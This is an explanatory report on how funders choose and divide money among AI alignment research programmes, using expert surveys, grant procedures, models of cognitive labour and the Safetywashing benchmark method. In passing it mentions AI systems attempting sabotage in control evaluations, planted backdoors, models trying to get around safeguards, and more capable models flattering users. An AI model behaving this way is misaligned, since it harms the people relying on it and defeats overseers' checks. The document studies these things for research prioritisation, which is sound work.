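Few alignment programmes are a single all-or-nothing problem, but logarithmic returns may still be a fair starting point for them. Cotton-Barratt extends the approach from one problem to a field of many, where researchers usually solve the easier ones first. In both cases, the formula is meant for when little is known about the work, so a funder who has seen a detailed plan should generally prefer an estimate based on that plan.

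### Asking specialists to rate the areas

A funder without such estimates can ask people who know the work. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Expert Survey* for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew. Only 53 did so, between December 2024 and March 2025.

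The respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of economic damage. The tractability statement was that an additional $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. They left out 29 areas with too few ratings and ranked the other 76.

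| Research area | Rank | Importance (number of ratings) | Tractability (number of ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting new abilities as models grow | 1 | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 3 | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4 | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 |
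| Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 15 | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 17.00 |
| Debate | 32 | 4.10 (10) | 3.50 (10) | 14.35 |
| Embedded agency, a branch of agent foundations | 59 | 3.55 (11) | 3.09 (11) | 10.96 |
| Feature and circuit analysis, a branch of interpretability | 60 | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | 69 | 3.10 (10) | 2.80 (10) | 8.68 |

Six of the top ten areas concern evaluation, specifically better tests for dangerous abilities, while theoretical work on the mathematics of training came last. Evaluation's high ranking needs careful interpretation because a good test reduces harm only if somebody acts on the result, and respondents had to assume that people would use the solutions. The two-year limit also favours work that produces results quickly. O'Brien and colleagues therefore list separately the areas that respondents considered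 important but hard to advance with $10 million, such as protecting a model's weights from theft and eliciting what a model knows but does not report. They suggest larger programmes of two to five years for the security work.

The exact order means little. Only three people rated the importance of the area in first place, and all three gave it the top mark. If a fourth had answered "neutral", its importance would have fallen to 4.5 and its promise to 19.1, level with the area now in fifth place. O'Brien and colleagues required an average of at least 4 on both questions, but two of the 15 areas they call most promising fall short of that.

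Even a dozen ratings can leave an area's rank very uncertain when respondents disagree. "Building verifiable and robust AI architectures" divided respondents more than any other area. It came 45th, with a promise score of 13.06 from 12 ratings on each question. The variances that O'Brien and colleagues report imply standard errors of about 0.47 for its importance and 0.50 for its tractability. If the errors are independent, the promise score has a standard error of about 2.5 and a 95% range of roughly 8 to 18. About 60 of the 76 areas have scores in that range. But all 16 people who rated the detection of hidden abilities gave fairly similar marks, so its place near the top is much more certain.

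The promise score also differs from the product of the three ratios. An additional $10 million is a fixed sum, so the question about tractability conveniently includes neglectedness already. But agreement is a poor measure of how much risk would fall. A respondent who strongly agrees that two areas would significantly reduce risk gives both a 5, even if they think one would reduce it a hundred times more. The highest promise score is less than five times the lowest, although the real differences could be far larger. A future survey could be more useful to funders if it asked for the percentage by which risk would fall.

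Only about one in ten of those invited took part, and because the survey was anonymous, nobody can check whether respondents favoured their own fields. Every area under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability received too few ratings to be ranked. This reflects who responded and is not evidence that such work lacks promise.

Surveying more experts would not remove the errors they share. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* found that alignment researchers could accurately predict how their colleagues would rate different research directions, although they generally doubted that current work was on course to solve alignment. Researchers who know the common view so well may be partly repeating it in their own ratings. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes dividing resources among research directions as hard to supervise, and notes that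 human researchers share biases.

Suppose each expert's error has a standard deviation of 1 mark. If the errors are independent, the error in the average of nine experts' scores has a standard deviation of about 0.33. If any two experts' errors have a correlation of 0.4, the figure is 0.68, and adding more experts could never bring it below 0.63. A funder would then gain more by finding a few well-informed people from outside the usual circles than by sending the same survey to another hundred people inside them.

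### How two funders choose

The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund to which governments, companies and charities have contributed £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries.

Staff assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team ability. They invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and helped them improve their theory of change, plan and budget. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then examined these, and 60 won grants.

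Most applicants were rejected at the first stage. About one in eight reached the shortlist, and about six in ten of those received funding. At least 699 of the 740 or more unsuccessful applications never reached the expert reviewers at the second stage. A funder using this procedure should look first at the early rejections to find out whether it is missing good ideas, perhaps by sending a random sample of 30 to the expert reviewers without telling them which applications had been rejected.

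The winners are also hard to compare. A group of economists will study the rules and incentives that surround AI systems. Physicists at Stanford will test a training method whose results should be easier to predict. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. A reviewer can say whether each team is capable and each plan feasible, but there is no common unit for measuring how much each project would reduce risk. UK AISI presents the variety as deliberate, because it believes alignment needs many disciplines.

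Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, put more of its judgement into the choice of areas. Its *TAIS RFP* (2025), the guide to a call for proposals on which it hoped to spend $40 million, describes 21 research areas. Open Philanthropy starred its favourites, put a dagger on areas where a proposal would have to meet a high bar, and left the rest unmarked. It advised applicants considering several areas to avoid those with daggers and preferably choose a starred one.

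Its reasons for four of the starred areas resemble the three factors, though it attached no numbers to them:

- **Inputs that make models misbehave.** These show how well developers can instil rules when they are really trying. Open Philanthropy wanted cases where a model competently pursues a bad goal, because it expected developers to fix mere mistakes as they made models more capable.
- **Control evaluations.** One team makes AI systems attempt sabotage while another tries to get useful work from them safely. The result is informative even if nobody knows whether real systems would attempt it.
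- **Backdoors.** Some researchers plant hidden triggers in models, as Hubinger and colleagues did, and others try to catch or repair them. Open Philanthropy thought the contest between attackers and defenders had already produced substantial progress.
- **Alternatives to adversarial training.** Adversarial training means training a model on inputs that make it fail. Open Philanthropy considered it the natural approach but thought that it generalised poorly and damaged models' abilities, so it wanted new ideas.

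The reason for seeking competent misbehaviour is about neglectedness, since it excludes work that companies would do anyway. The reason for backdoors is about tractability and relies on recent progress, much as Laudan's rule for pursuit does. Work on unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, had no star. Open Philanthropy wrote that existing methods "utterly fail" to remove it. People could take such a failure as evidence of low tractability or as a sign that the area needs new ideas, and Open Philanthropy took the similar weakness of adversarial training in the second way. A written estimate for each area would have made it easier to see why the two cases differed.

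The specialists ranked defence against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's rules) only 51st and defence against backdoors 36th, but this conflicts with Open Philanthropy's priorities less than it appears to. O'Brien and colleagues described these areas largely as matters of security, while Open Philanthropy was more interested in what they reveal about misaligned models. Open Philanthropy's version of the jailbreak area is closer to evaluating deception and scheming, which the specialists ranked third. Comparing two rankings therefore requires reading the descriptions of the areas as well as their labels.

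### Criticism of informal judgement, and the reply

Open Philanthropy's call explained its preferences among areas, but the head of an AI policy group that several funders had turned down has argued publicly that the main AI safety funders judge individual proposals informally. He says they apply no formal criteria to most applications for governance work, and that the decision-makers have almost no experience at traditional foundations. His group's rejection letters contained no scores or benchmarks, so he could not tell what would have counted as success.

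He proposes a written rubric that sets the points for each criterion and what an applicant must do to earn them. Funders could still overrule the total if they explained why. He argues that without a rubric, funders may support whatever appeals to them and never notice. They also can't easily learn from experience, because nobody can observe whether a grant has made a catastrophe less likely.

His evidence is mainly about governance and political advocacy. It comes largely from his own group's applications and the experience of a few other applicants, and rejected applicants are not neutral witnesses. A short letter also does not show that the funder discussed the application carelessly. Funders of technical research may work differently. The Alignment Project, at least, has named criteria, outside reviewers and a board, though its announcement does not give the weight of each criterion.

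Funders have some good reasons to rely on expert judgement. An advocacy group rewarded for the number of meetings it holds with officials can hold many useless ones, and an alignment team could similarly produce many useless papers or benchmark results. Some funders also want evaluators who think differently from one another. At the Long-Term Future Fund, whose managers have since decided to close it, one evaluator gave each application a score from −5 to +5, others could add theirs, and the fund approved the grant if the average met a threshold, which was once between 2.0 and 2.5 and later 2.9. This let evaluators apply different principles, but an applicant could not tell what a score of 2 meant, and the evaluators could have been scoring different things.

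The critic replies that a good rubric can also measure quality, and that food inspectors use checklists without lowering hygiene standards. But inspectors know what makes people ill, and a funder choosing between debate and agent foundations lacks equivalent knowledge, so points for "likely effect on risk" would be as subjective as a general impression. A rubric would still be useful because it would make evaluators consider the same matters for every proposal and show where they disagree. It should include some predictions that later events can test, such as whether the team will finish its main experiment within two years. Longview Philanthropy, another funder, says it includes numerical predictions when it recommends a grant. Recording predictions for rejected proposals as well would let a funder discover which kinds of work it tends to underestimate.

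### Agreement between reviewers and the case for drawing lots

Medical research gives some idea of how much any review procedure can achieve. The psychologist Elizabeth Pier and her colleagues had 43 scientists review 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Two reviewers of the same application agreed no more closely than two reviewers of different ones. The agency had eventually funded all 25, so the scientists were comparing good proposals with one another. They would probably have agreed more about a mixture of good and bad ones.

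Scores do partly predict results. The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied more than 130,000 grants from the same agency and found that grants scored one standard deviation worse produced about 7% fewer publications and received about 15% fewer citations. But when Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall looked only at grants in the best-scoring fifth, scores poorly predicted which would be most productive. Reviewers seem much better at recognising weak proposals than at ranking strong ones. Alignment reviewers may do worse, since their field has fewer agreed standards. Because a paper can be cited without making any AI system safer, they also need to predict its effect on safety, which is harder than predicting citations.

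Adding reviewers can reduce the noise in scores. If two reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.2, the average of three reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.43, where 1 means no random error. A funder would need 12 reviewers to reach 0.75. Few funders can find 12 suitable experts for each proposal, and averaging their scores would not remove a bias they all share.

Fang and Casadevall have argued for a partial lottery instead. Reviewers reject the weak proposals, and the funder draws lots among the rest. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used this method in a scheme for unconventional ideas. In another version, the funder first accepts the proposals that every reviewer considers outstanding. If the Alignment Project's reviewers had agreed that 40 of the 101 shortlisted proposals were excellent and 21 were poor, they could have funded the 40 excellent ones and drawn lots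 for the last 20 grants among the 40 proposals in between.

A lottery among proposals that pass an initial review saves reviewers from arguing over differences they cannot reliably detect. It also gives unfashionable programmes the same chance as popular ones. The objection is that a draw discards information that is useful even when it is weak. Applicants might also take less care over their proposals if they only had to pass the initial review. In alignment, some projects could mainly make AI systems more capable, so reviewers would have to exclude those before the draw.

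Drawing lots would give funders a comparison group, which they now lack, because the 20 winners and 20 losers in the example would differ only by chance. A funder could follow both groups for three years to see what difference the money made, and whether the losers found support elsewhere, left the field, or did the same work more slowly. With 20 in each group, a single round would reveal only large effects, but combining the results of several rounds could reveal smaller ones.

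## Dividing people and money among programmes

A funder who has ranked several programmes still has to decide how much to give each. A research community may do better if some of its members work on an approach that they all consider less promising, so the top-ranked programme should not necessarily get everything.

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or guess at structures and build models of them. Everyone agrees that a chemist is more likely to succeed with X-rays, so every chemist uses them. But only model-building can solve this molecule, so the chemists never find its structure.

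Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory. Kitcher thinks geology was better off because they did, even if du Toit's own choice was unreasonable on the evidence.

The chemists could all believe in the better method while some of them work on the weaker one. That choice makes sense for someone who cares whether the community succeeds, but Kitcher argues that a scientist who wants only to reach the truth personally should pursue the method most likely to get there.

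### A hundred researchers and two approaches

In Kitcher's simplest model, an approach with n people working on it succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is its chance of success with unlimited people, and k measures how quickly the probability approaches p as people join. Each additional person raises the probability by less than the one before.

Suppose a field has 100 researchers and two independent approaches. The first succeeds with probability 0.7(1 − e^(−n/20)) and the second with probability 0.4(1 − e^(−n/20)), where n is the number of researchers working on that approach.

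| People on first approach | People on second | First succeeds | Second succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.695 | 0 | 0.695 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.692 | 0.157 | 0.741 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.687 | 0.253 | 0.766 |
| 60 | 40 | 0.665 | 0.346 | 0.781 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.643 | 0.367 | 0.774 |

For the 60/40 split, the last column is 1 − (1 − 0.665)(1 − 0.346) = 0.781. Moving 40 people from the first approach to the second lowers the first's chance of success by only 3 percentage points and gives the second a 35% chance. The best split puts 62 or 63 people on the first approach, but anything between 50 and 70 does almost as well, so a funder doesn't need precise estimates. Moving ten people to the second approach is enough to get more than half of the possible gain.

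A small field should concentrate its people on one approach. With these figures, a community of 25 or fewer does best with everyone on the first approach, because each extra person there still adds a lot.

To simplify the algebra, Kitcher assumed that the two approaches could not both succeed. The chance that one of them succeeds is then the sum of their separate chances, and the community should divide whenever ln(p₁/p₂) is less than kN, where p₁ and p₂ are the two values of p and N is the number of researchers. With 100 researchers and k = 1/20, kN is 5, so the second approach should get at least some people unless the first is about 148 times as promising. The worked example has to treat the approaches as independent instead, because 0.7 and 0.4 add up to more than 1.

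### What researchers do when they compete for credit

Few researchers take orders from a central planner. Kitcher therefore describes a second group of chemists, who care only about winning a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone working on it has the same chance of winning the prize.

In the worked example, suppose each successful approach brings one prize. With all 100 people on the first approach, each person has about a 0.7% chance of winning. The first person to switch would have a 2% chance, so people start to switch. They stop when 68 are on the first approach and 32 are on the second, because everyone then has about a 1% chance. The chance that at least one approach succeeds is then 0.780, almost the best possible. Selfish researchers do much better here than researchers who all choose the approach they think best.

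The first approach still ends up slightly overcrowded, because each person there looks at the average chance of winning, about 1%, although the 68th person raises the approach's chance of success by only about 0.1 percentage points. *On the Direction of Innovation* gives the same gap between average and marginal value as one reason too many people enter research races.

Competition works less well if an approach needs a critical mass. In Kitcher's second model, an approach's chance of success rises slowly as the first researchers join, then faster, and then levels off. Suppose the second approach needs 40 people to reach its full 0.4 chance, and that with n people, up to 40, its chance is 0.4 × (3(n/40)² − 2(n/40)³). If the other 99 researchers are on the first approach, one person working alone on the second has a 0.07% chance of a prize, about a tenth of their chance on the first, so nobody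 switches alone. If 12 people moved together, each would have a 0.72% chance, slightly more than by staying. Kitcher concludes that laboratory directors who can move a whole team may help the field. A funder can do the same by paying for a team of 12 instead of offering 12 separate fellowships in different years.

In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) uses similar reasoning to explain why scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close the others were. He argues that this rule divides effort efficiently when a second success adds little to what society gains from the first. For example, once chemists know a molecule's structure, finding it again is not very useful.

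Later work gives reasons to doubt both how strong the rule is and how well it works. Stein (2021) used records from structural biology to compare the winners and losers of races to publish. The losing teams were only 2.5% less likely to publish and received 20% fewer citations, so they still received substantial credit. Romero objects in *Novelty vs. Replicability* (2017) that the case for the rule assumes published findings will hold up when other scientists repeat the work. The rule discourages scientists from checking because it rewards only the first result.

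Alignment fits Strevens's condition poorly, because a second safeguard that works for different reasons could prevent a disaster when the first one fails. Both approaches succeed 23% of the time under the 60/40 split, but the calculation counts this as no better than one success, so it understates the value of dividing the researchers. The poor fit also means that funders should not rely on competition for credit to support second solutions and replications. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, likewise argues that the division of effort depends on institutions as well as on an invisible hand.

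### When both approaches depend on one assumption

The gain from dividing effort depends on the approaches failing for different reasons. Suppose both approaches work only if a model's written reasoning reveals what it is trying to do. We can isolate the effect of this shared assumption by keeping each approach's overall chance of success the same and changing only how often they fail together.

If the assumption has an 80% chance of being true, the ceilings of 0.7 and 0.4 rise to 0.875 and 0.5 when it is true. A 60/40 split then succeeds with probability 0.8 × [1 − (1 − 0.831)(1 − 0.432)] = 0.723.

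| Chance that the shared assumption is true | All on first approach | 60/40 split | Gain from splitting (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.695 | 0.781 | 8.6 |
| 90% | 0.695 | 0.755 | 6.0 |
| 80% | 0.695 | 0.723 | 2.8 |
| 70% | 0.695 | 0.682 | −1.3 |

At 80%, two-thirds of the gain is gone. At 70%, splitting does harm, because the first approach is almost certain to work whenever the second could. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* makes the related point that scientists who pursue projects with highly correlated risks should expect to duplicate one another's successes.

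A weaker programme can therefore be a better addition than a stronger one. If a funder replaces the second approach with a third that has a ceiling of 0.3 but does not need the assumption, and puts 40 people on it, the chance that at least one approach works is 0.752, compared with 0.723 for the stronger approach that shares the assumption. Any independent approach with a ceiling above about 0.2 would be an improvement. A funder should check which assumptions each programme depends on before counting programmes as separate bets.

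Some alignment programmes that look different share assumptions of this kind. Arb Research's review describes chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read a model's written reasoning to catch bad intentions. This depends on the reasoning accurately recording how the model reaches its answers. Iterative alignment, the review's name for work such as training on human feedback, may also assume that a model's thoughts are at least partly visible, so the two could easily fail together. AI control instead assumes that a model is misaligned and trying to get around its safeguards, and looks for ways to get useful work from it anyway, so it is more likely to keep working if the other two fail.

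### Exploring a field that nobody has mapped

In Kitcher's model, researchers know roughly how promising each approach is. He defends this assumption as an idealisation of ordinary judgements, such as the feeling that too many people are using one method. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) wanted a model in which scientists know only what they and others have already tried.

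They represented a research topic as a grid of 101 by 101 squares. Each square represents an approach, which is a particular combination of questions, instruments, methods and background theory. The square's height represents the importance of what scientists would learn by using that approach. Most of the grid is flat, except for two hills.

Each simulated scientist followed one of three rules for moving over this grid. "Controls" ignored everyone else and tried to climb. "Followers" preferred squares that others had already visited, and "mavericks" avoided them. Weisberg and Muldoon reported that mavericks far outperformed the others, and that adding a few mavericks to a group of followers made the followers more productive. This seemed to be a good argument for funding a few unconventional researchers to lead the rest.

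Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found mistakes in the original code for two of the three rules. On flat ground, the controls stood still 98% of the time. Ten of them took an average of 6,075 steps to find both peaks, while ten scientists wandering at random until they reached a hill took 249. The followers' code let them move to a visited square that was equally good, when it should have required a better one, so most of them stepped back and forth between two squares for the whole simulation.

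With the error corrected, the mavericks no longer helped the followers. When Alexander and colleagues added 50 mavericks to a group of 100 followers, the share of important squares that the followers explored fell from 23% to 21%. The combined group did better only because the mavericks explored squares of their own. The followers may even have hindered the mavericks, since 50 mavericks explored 19% of the important squares alongside 100 followers but only 12% alongside 400.

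These errors do not affect Kitcher's argument. Alexander and colleagues distinguish between scientists who work on different projects and scientists who choose projects in different ways. Kitcher needs only the first kind of difference, and a funder can produce it by paying for several approaches. The second kind may still be useful in some fields. *The epistemic division of labor revisited* (Thoma, 2015) also criticises the original model but offers another in which a mixture of explorers and followers has an advantage, subject to a restriction. Alexander and colleagues argue more generally that any such benefit depends on the shape of the landscape, which the scientists exploring it may have no way to know.

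### Sharing results too quickly

Even a well-divided field can lose its diversity if early results persuade everyone to abandon the same approach. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this with simulated scientists who choose between two methods, test the one they prefer, and see some of their colleagues' results. Groups in which everyone saw everyone else's results agreed sooner but were more likely to settle on the worse method. In *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, Muldoon (2013) reviews Zollman's work alongside the models of Kitcher, Strevens, and Weisberg and Muldoon, and traces many of the benefits of dividing labour to differences among researchers.

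A simplified example shows how this can happen. An old method is known to solve 50% of problems. A new one solves 55%, but nobody knows its success rate yet. Five teams each try the new method on ten problems and drop it if it solves fewer than five.

If the teams pool their 50 results, there is a 20% chance that the new method looks worse and all five drop it at once. Nobody then collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. If each team looks only at its own results, it has a 26% chance of dropping the method, but the chance that all five do so is about 0.1%.

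However, separate teams learn more slowly when the new method really is worse. If it solves only 45% of problems, there is a 97% chance that at least one team will carry on with it after the first ten trials.

Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later varied the settings of Zollman's model and found that limiting communication helped only when the problem was hard, with few scientists, small samples and methods of nearly equal quality. In the example, giving each team 100 problems instead of ten reduces the chance of a mistaken joint decision from 20% to about 1%, so keeping the teams apart has little further benefit.

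Many alignment experiments use small samples and few teams run them, so one team's discouraging early results could plausibly lead others to abandon a programme too soon. Hiding results would be a bad remedy, because one team may discover a flaw in a safeguard that others are using. A funder can let everyone see the results and still promise a second team enough money to finish its own tests, even if the first team's early results are discouraging.

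### Where alignment researchers work now

Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on iterative alignment, and that most of the industry pays for it. The estimate is rough because the same people also make products more useful. Even so, one more researcher would probably add little. If the approach needed ten times as many people as in the worked example to achieve the same share of its potential, the 501st researcher would add only about 8% as much as the first.

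This work relies on strong assumptions. Two that Arb Research lists are that aligning a model is easier than making it capable, and that training a model to do what people want also teaches it to avoid what they don't want. At least ten other programmes in the review aim at the average case, including filtering harmful material from training data and writing detailed rules for models to follow. A long list of programmes can therefore look diverse even when many of them depend on models being fairly cooperative.

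The review also excludes security and most policy work, and the reviewers admit that they mostly capture research that is already clear enough to write a paper about. Early conceptual work is therefore probably more common than the list suggests, though it is very unlikely to involve close to 500 people.

In 2023 Anthropic said it was spreading its research over easy, intermediate and hard scenarios because it was uncertain how difficult alignment would be. If alignment is easy, the main task is to make present methods reliable. If it is extremely hard, the most useful research may be evidence that persuades people to stop. Anthropic still had doubts in 2026 about generalising from weaker models, so the uncertainty remains. It is still a reason to hold a portfolio, but it does not determine how large each part should be. The company's shift of staff towards safeguards late in 2026 shows that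 it is willing to change the balance, but not how much it spends on the hardest scenario.

### Whether to avoid programmes that may fail

Worley (2019), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, gives a reason for supporting fewer programmes. He expects very advanced AI to lead either to enormous benefits or to catastrophe, with little in between. Wrongly rejecting a method that would have worked delays the benefits, but wrongly trusting one that does not work may lead to catastrophe. He concludes that, all else equal, alignment researchers should prefer missing a good programme to pursuing one that will unexpectedly fail.

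Worley defines the worse mistake in his abstract as pursuing a programme that fails, but in his introduction as believing that a method will work when it won't. Only the second mistake can lead directly to catastrophe, because a company might release a dangerous system if it trusts a method that doesn't work. A team that pursues a failed idea for five years loses that time. Worley's argument is about when to believe a method will work, and it needs another step before it applies to which programmes to pursue.

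The missing step could be that more programmes create more chances for a failed approach to pass the final check. Suppose that, in the earlier example with two independent approaches, a failed approach still passes 5% of the time. Companies rely on whichever approach passes, and choose at random if both do. A stricter check would pass only 2% of failed approaches, but would also reject 5% of those that work. The table shows the results for both checks.

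| Division of researchers | Final check | Companies rely on a method that works | Companies rely on one that doesn't | No method passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | Ordinary | 69.5% | 1.5% | 28.9% |
| 60/40 | Ordinary | 76.7% | 3.5% | 19.8% |
| 100/0 | Strict | 66.1% | 0.6% | 33.3% |
| 60/40 | Strict | 74.8% | 1.4% | 23.8% |

Under the ordinary check, dividing the researchers more than doubles the chance of relying on a false success, so Worley's concern is justified. But dividing them under a strict check is better on both counts than concentrating them under the ordinary one. The standard for acceptance can provide most of the protection against false success, without researchers having to give up the second approach.

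Someone who cares only about avoiding false success would still choose 100/0 with the strict check, but this leaves the field with no accepted method a third of the time. Worley treats this as a delay, which is reasonable if everyone waits. If someone builds a dangerous system anyway, having no method could be as bad as having a false one. On these figures, the 60/40 split is safer if somebody would go ahead in more than about 9% of the cases where no method passes.

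Worley himself accepts that the chance of success can outweigh the risk of false success. He considers whether alignment methods should assume that an advanced AI has a mind. It seems safer to assume that it doesn't, because a method that deals only with algorithms and behaviour should work either way. But he thinks such methods are very unlikely to succeed, so he recommends assuming that the AI has a mind, despite the greater risk.

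Part of his reason is the optimiser's curse, which is that the option with the highest estimated value tends to be one that people have overestimated. This also supports dividing researchers. If the favourite approach in the worked example really has a ceiling of 0.55 instead of 0.7, putting everyone on it succeeds 55% of the time and the 60/40 split succeeds 69% of the time, so splitting adds 14 percentage points instead of 9.

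Worley's caution does apply to pursuit when the research is dangerous, for instance because it would make models much more capable before anyone knew whether the safety method worked. It also applies when the people who developed a method decide whether it is ready to use, since years of work on an idea can make them reluctant to see that it has failed. A funder can reduce the second danger by paying a separate team to run the final check.

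## Testing whether a safety benchmark measures safety or general capability

A separate team can run a final check honestly and still be misled if its tests measure the wrong thing. A common problem is that models do better on a safety test merely by becoming more capable. A company could then train a larger model, see its safety scores rise, and announce progress on safety without having done any safety research. Critics call this safetywashing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) devised a way to find the benchmarks that allow it. They want researchers to aim for differential safety progress, meaning improvement in safety beyond what general gains in capability would bring.

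### From many scores to one correlation

Their founding study covered 26 chat models, which developers had trained to follow instructions, and 27 base models, which had only learned to predict text. For each group, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run every model on several tests of general ability. Ren and colleagues used 12, including tests of mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense.
2. Standardise the scores on each test by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, so that every test has the same spread.
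3. Find the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most. It accounted for 70.8% of the variation among chat models and 78.3% among base models.
4. Multiply each model's standardised scores by those weights and add them up. The total is the model's capabilities score.
5. Run the same models on a safety benchmark, scored so that higher means safer, and compute the rank correlation between the safety scores and the capabilities scores.

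The last step gives the benchmark's capabilities correlation. The table shows the procedure for five invented models and only two tests of ability. The first principal component always weights two positively correlated tests equally, so each model's capabilities score is the sum of its two standardised scores divided by √2.

| Model | Test 1 (standardised) | Test 2 (standardised) | Capabilities score | Capability rank | Safety score | Safety rank |
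|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 (−1.41) | 40 (0) | −1.0 | 2 | 55 | 1 |
| B | 50 (−0.71) | 20 (−1.41) | −1.5 | 1 | 61 | 2 |
| C | 60 (0) | 30 (−0.71) | −0.5 | 3 | 70 | 3 |
| D | 70 (0.71) | 50 (0.71) | 1.0 | 4 | 88 | 5 |
| E | 80 (1.41) | 60 (1.41) | 2.0 | 5 | 82 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Four of the five models have ranks that differ by one, so Σd² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%.

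The formula uses only ranks, so it ignores how much the safety scores differ. If the five models had scored 70.1, 70.2, 70.3, 70.5 and 70.4, the correlation would still be 80%, but a gain of 0.4 points would support only a weak safety claim. Ren and colleagues therefore also look at the slope, and consider a benchmark most open to abuse when both the correlation and the slope are high. They also repeat the last step using the computing power used to train each model instead of its capabilities score, and usually get similar results.

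### What the 2024 study found

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 89% | 91% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% | 70% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% | 70% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people are likely to prefer | 79% | 64% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | Resists them | −31% | −79% |
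| Jailbreaks written by an AI model (TAP) | Resists them | −43% | −79% |
| Jailbreaks found by automatic search (GCG) | Resists them | −28% | −62% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids ruthless behaviour in text games | −50% | −48% |
| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the user's opinion back | −67% | −66% |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −88% | −93% |

For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance tests, have a correlation of about 82%. In the chat models, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so TruthfulQA correlated with general ability at least as strongly as one ability test usually does with another. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low, and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined closely tracked capability.

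A negative correlation means that more capable models scored as less safe. The more capable chat models of 2024 were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear, so a company could not have improved its sycophancy score just by training a bigger model. WMDP has a strong negative correlation because it tests dangerous knowledge and the score is inverted, so a model that knows more science does worse. It measures capability about as closely as ETHICS does, but nobody can use it for safetywashing, because greater capability lowers the score.

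Capability was much more strongly linked to jailbreak results in base models than in chat models. Base models have had no training in refusal, so the more capable ones presumably gave more useful answers to harmful requests. The weaker link in chat models suggests that their resistance to jailbreaks depended a good deal on how each developer trained them.

These results are hard to guess from a description of the benchmark. BBQ, a test of social bias, has one set of questions where the context leaves the answer open and another where the context settles it. Among chat models, the correlation was −37% for the open questions and 77% for the settled ones. BBQ includes the settled questions as a check on reading comprehension, but Ren and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind reported results on them as a measure of safety.

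Companies seeking good publicity are only one source of safetywashing. People also tend to accept work as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it, and applicants may describe capability work in terms of safety to win grants. A funder can ask applicants to report the capabilities correlation of any benchmark they promise to improve on, as Ren and colleagues recommend for all new safety evaluations.

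The figures are imprecise. The usual approximation for 26 independent models gives a 95% range of about 64% to 92% for ETHICS, and −60% to 12% for the automatically found jailbreaks. But the models were not independent, since eight of the 26 were different sizes of Qwen-1.5. The difference between ETHICS and jailbreak resistance is large enough to be meaningful despite this uncertainty, but a difference between 79% and 62% is not.

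### How a scoring rule can change the answer

Two ways of scoring the same answers can lead to opposite conclusions about a benchmark. Ren and colleagues show this for calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the questions it answers with 70% confidence.

People often measure calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model gives a set of answers with confidence c, and a fraction a of them are right. The squared difference is (1 − c)² for each right answer and c² for each wrong one, so the average is

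a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = (c − a)² + a(1 − a)

The term (c − a)² is the calibration error, because it is zero when confidence equals accuracy. The other term, a(1 − a), called refinement, doesn't contain the model's confidence. Above 50% accuracy, it shrinks as the model gets more answers right.

| | Confidence | Accuracy | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
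| Model P | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Model Q | 99% | 90% | 0.008 | 0.090 | 0.098 |

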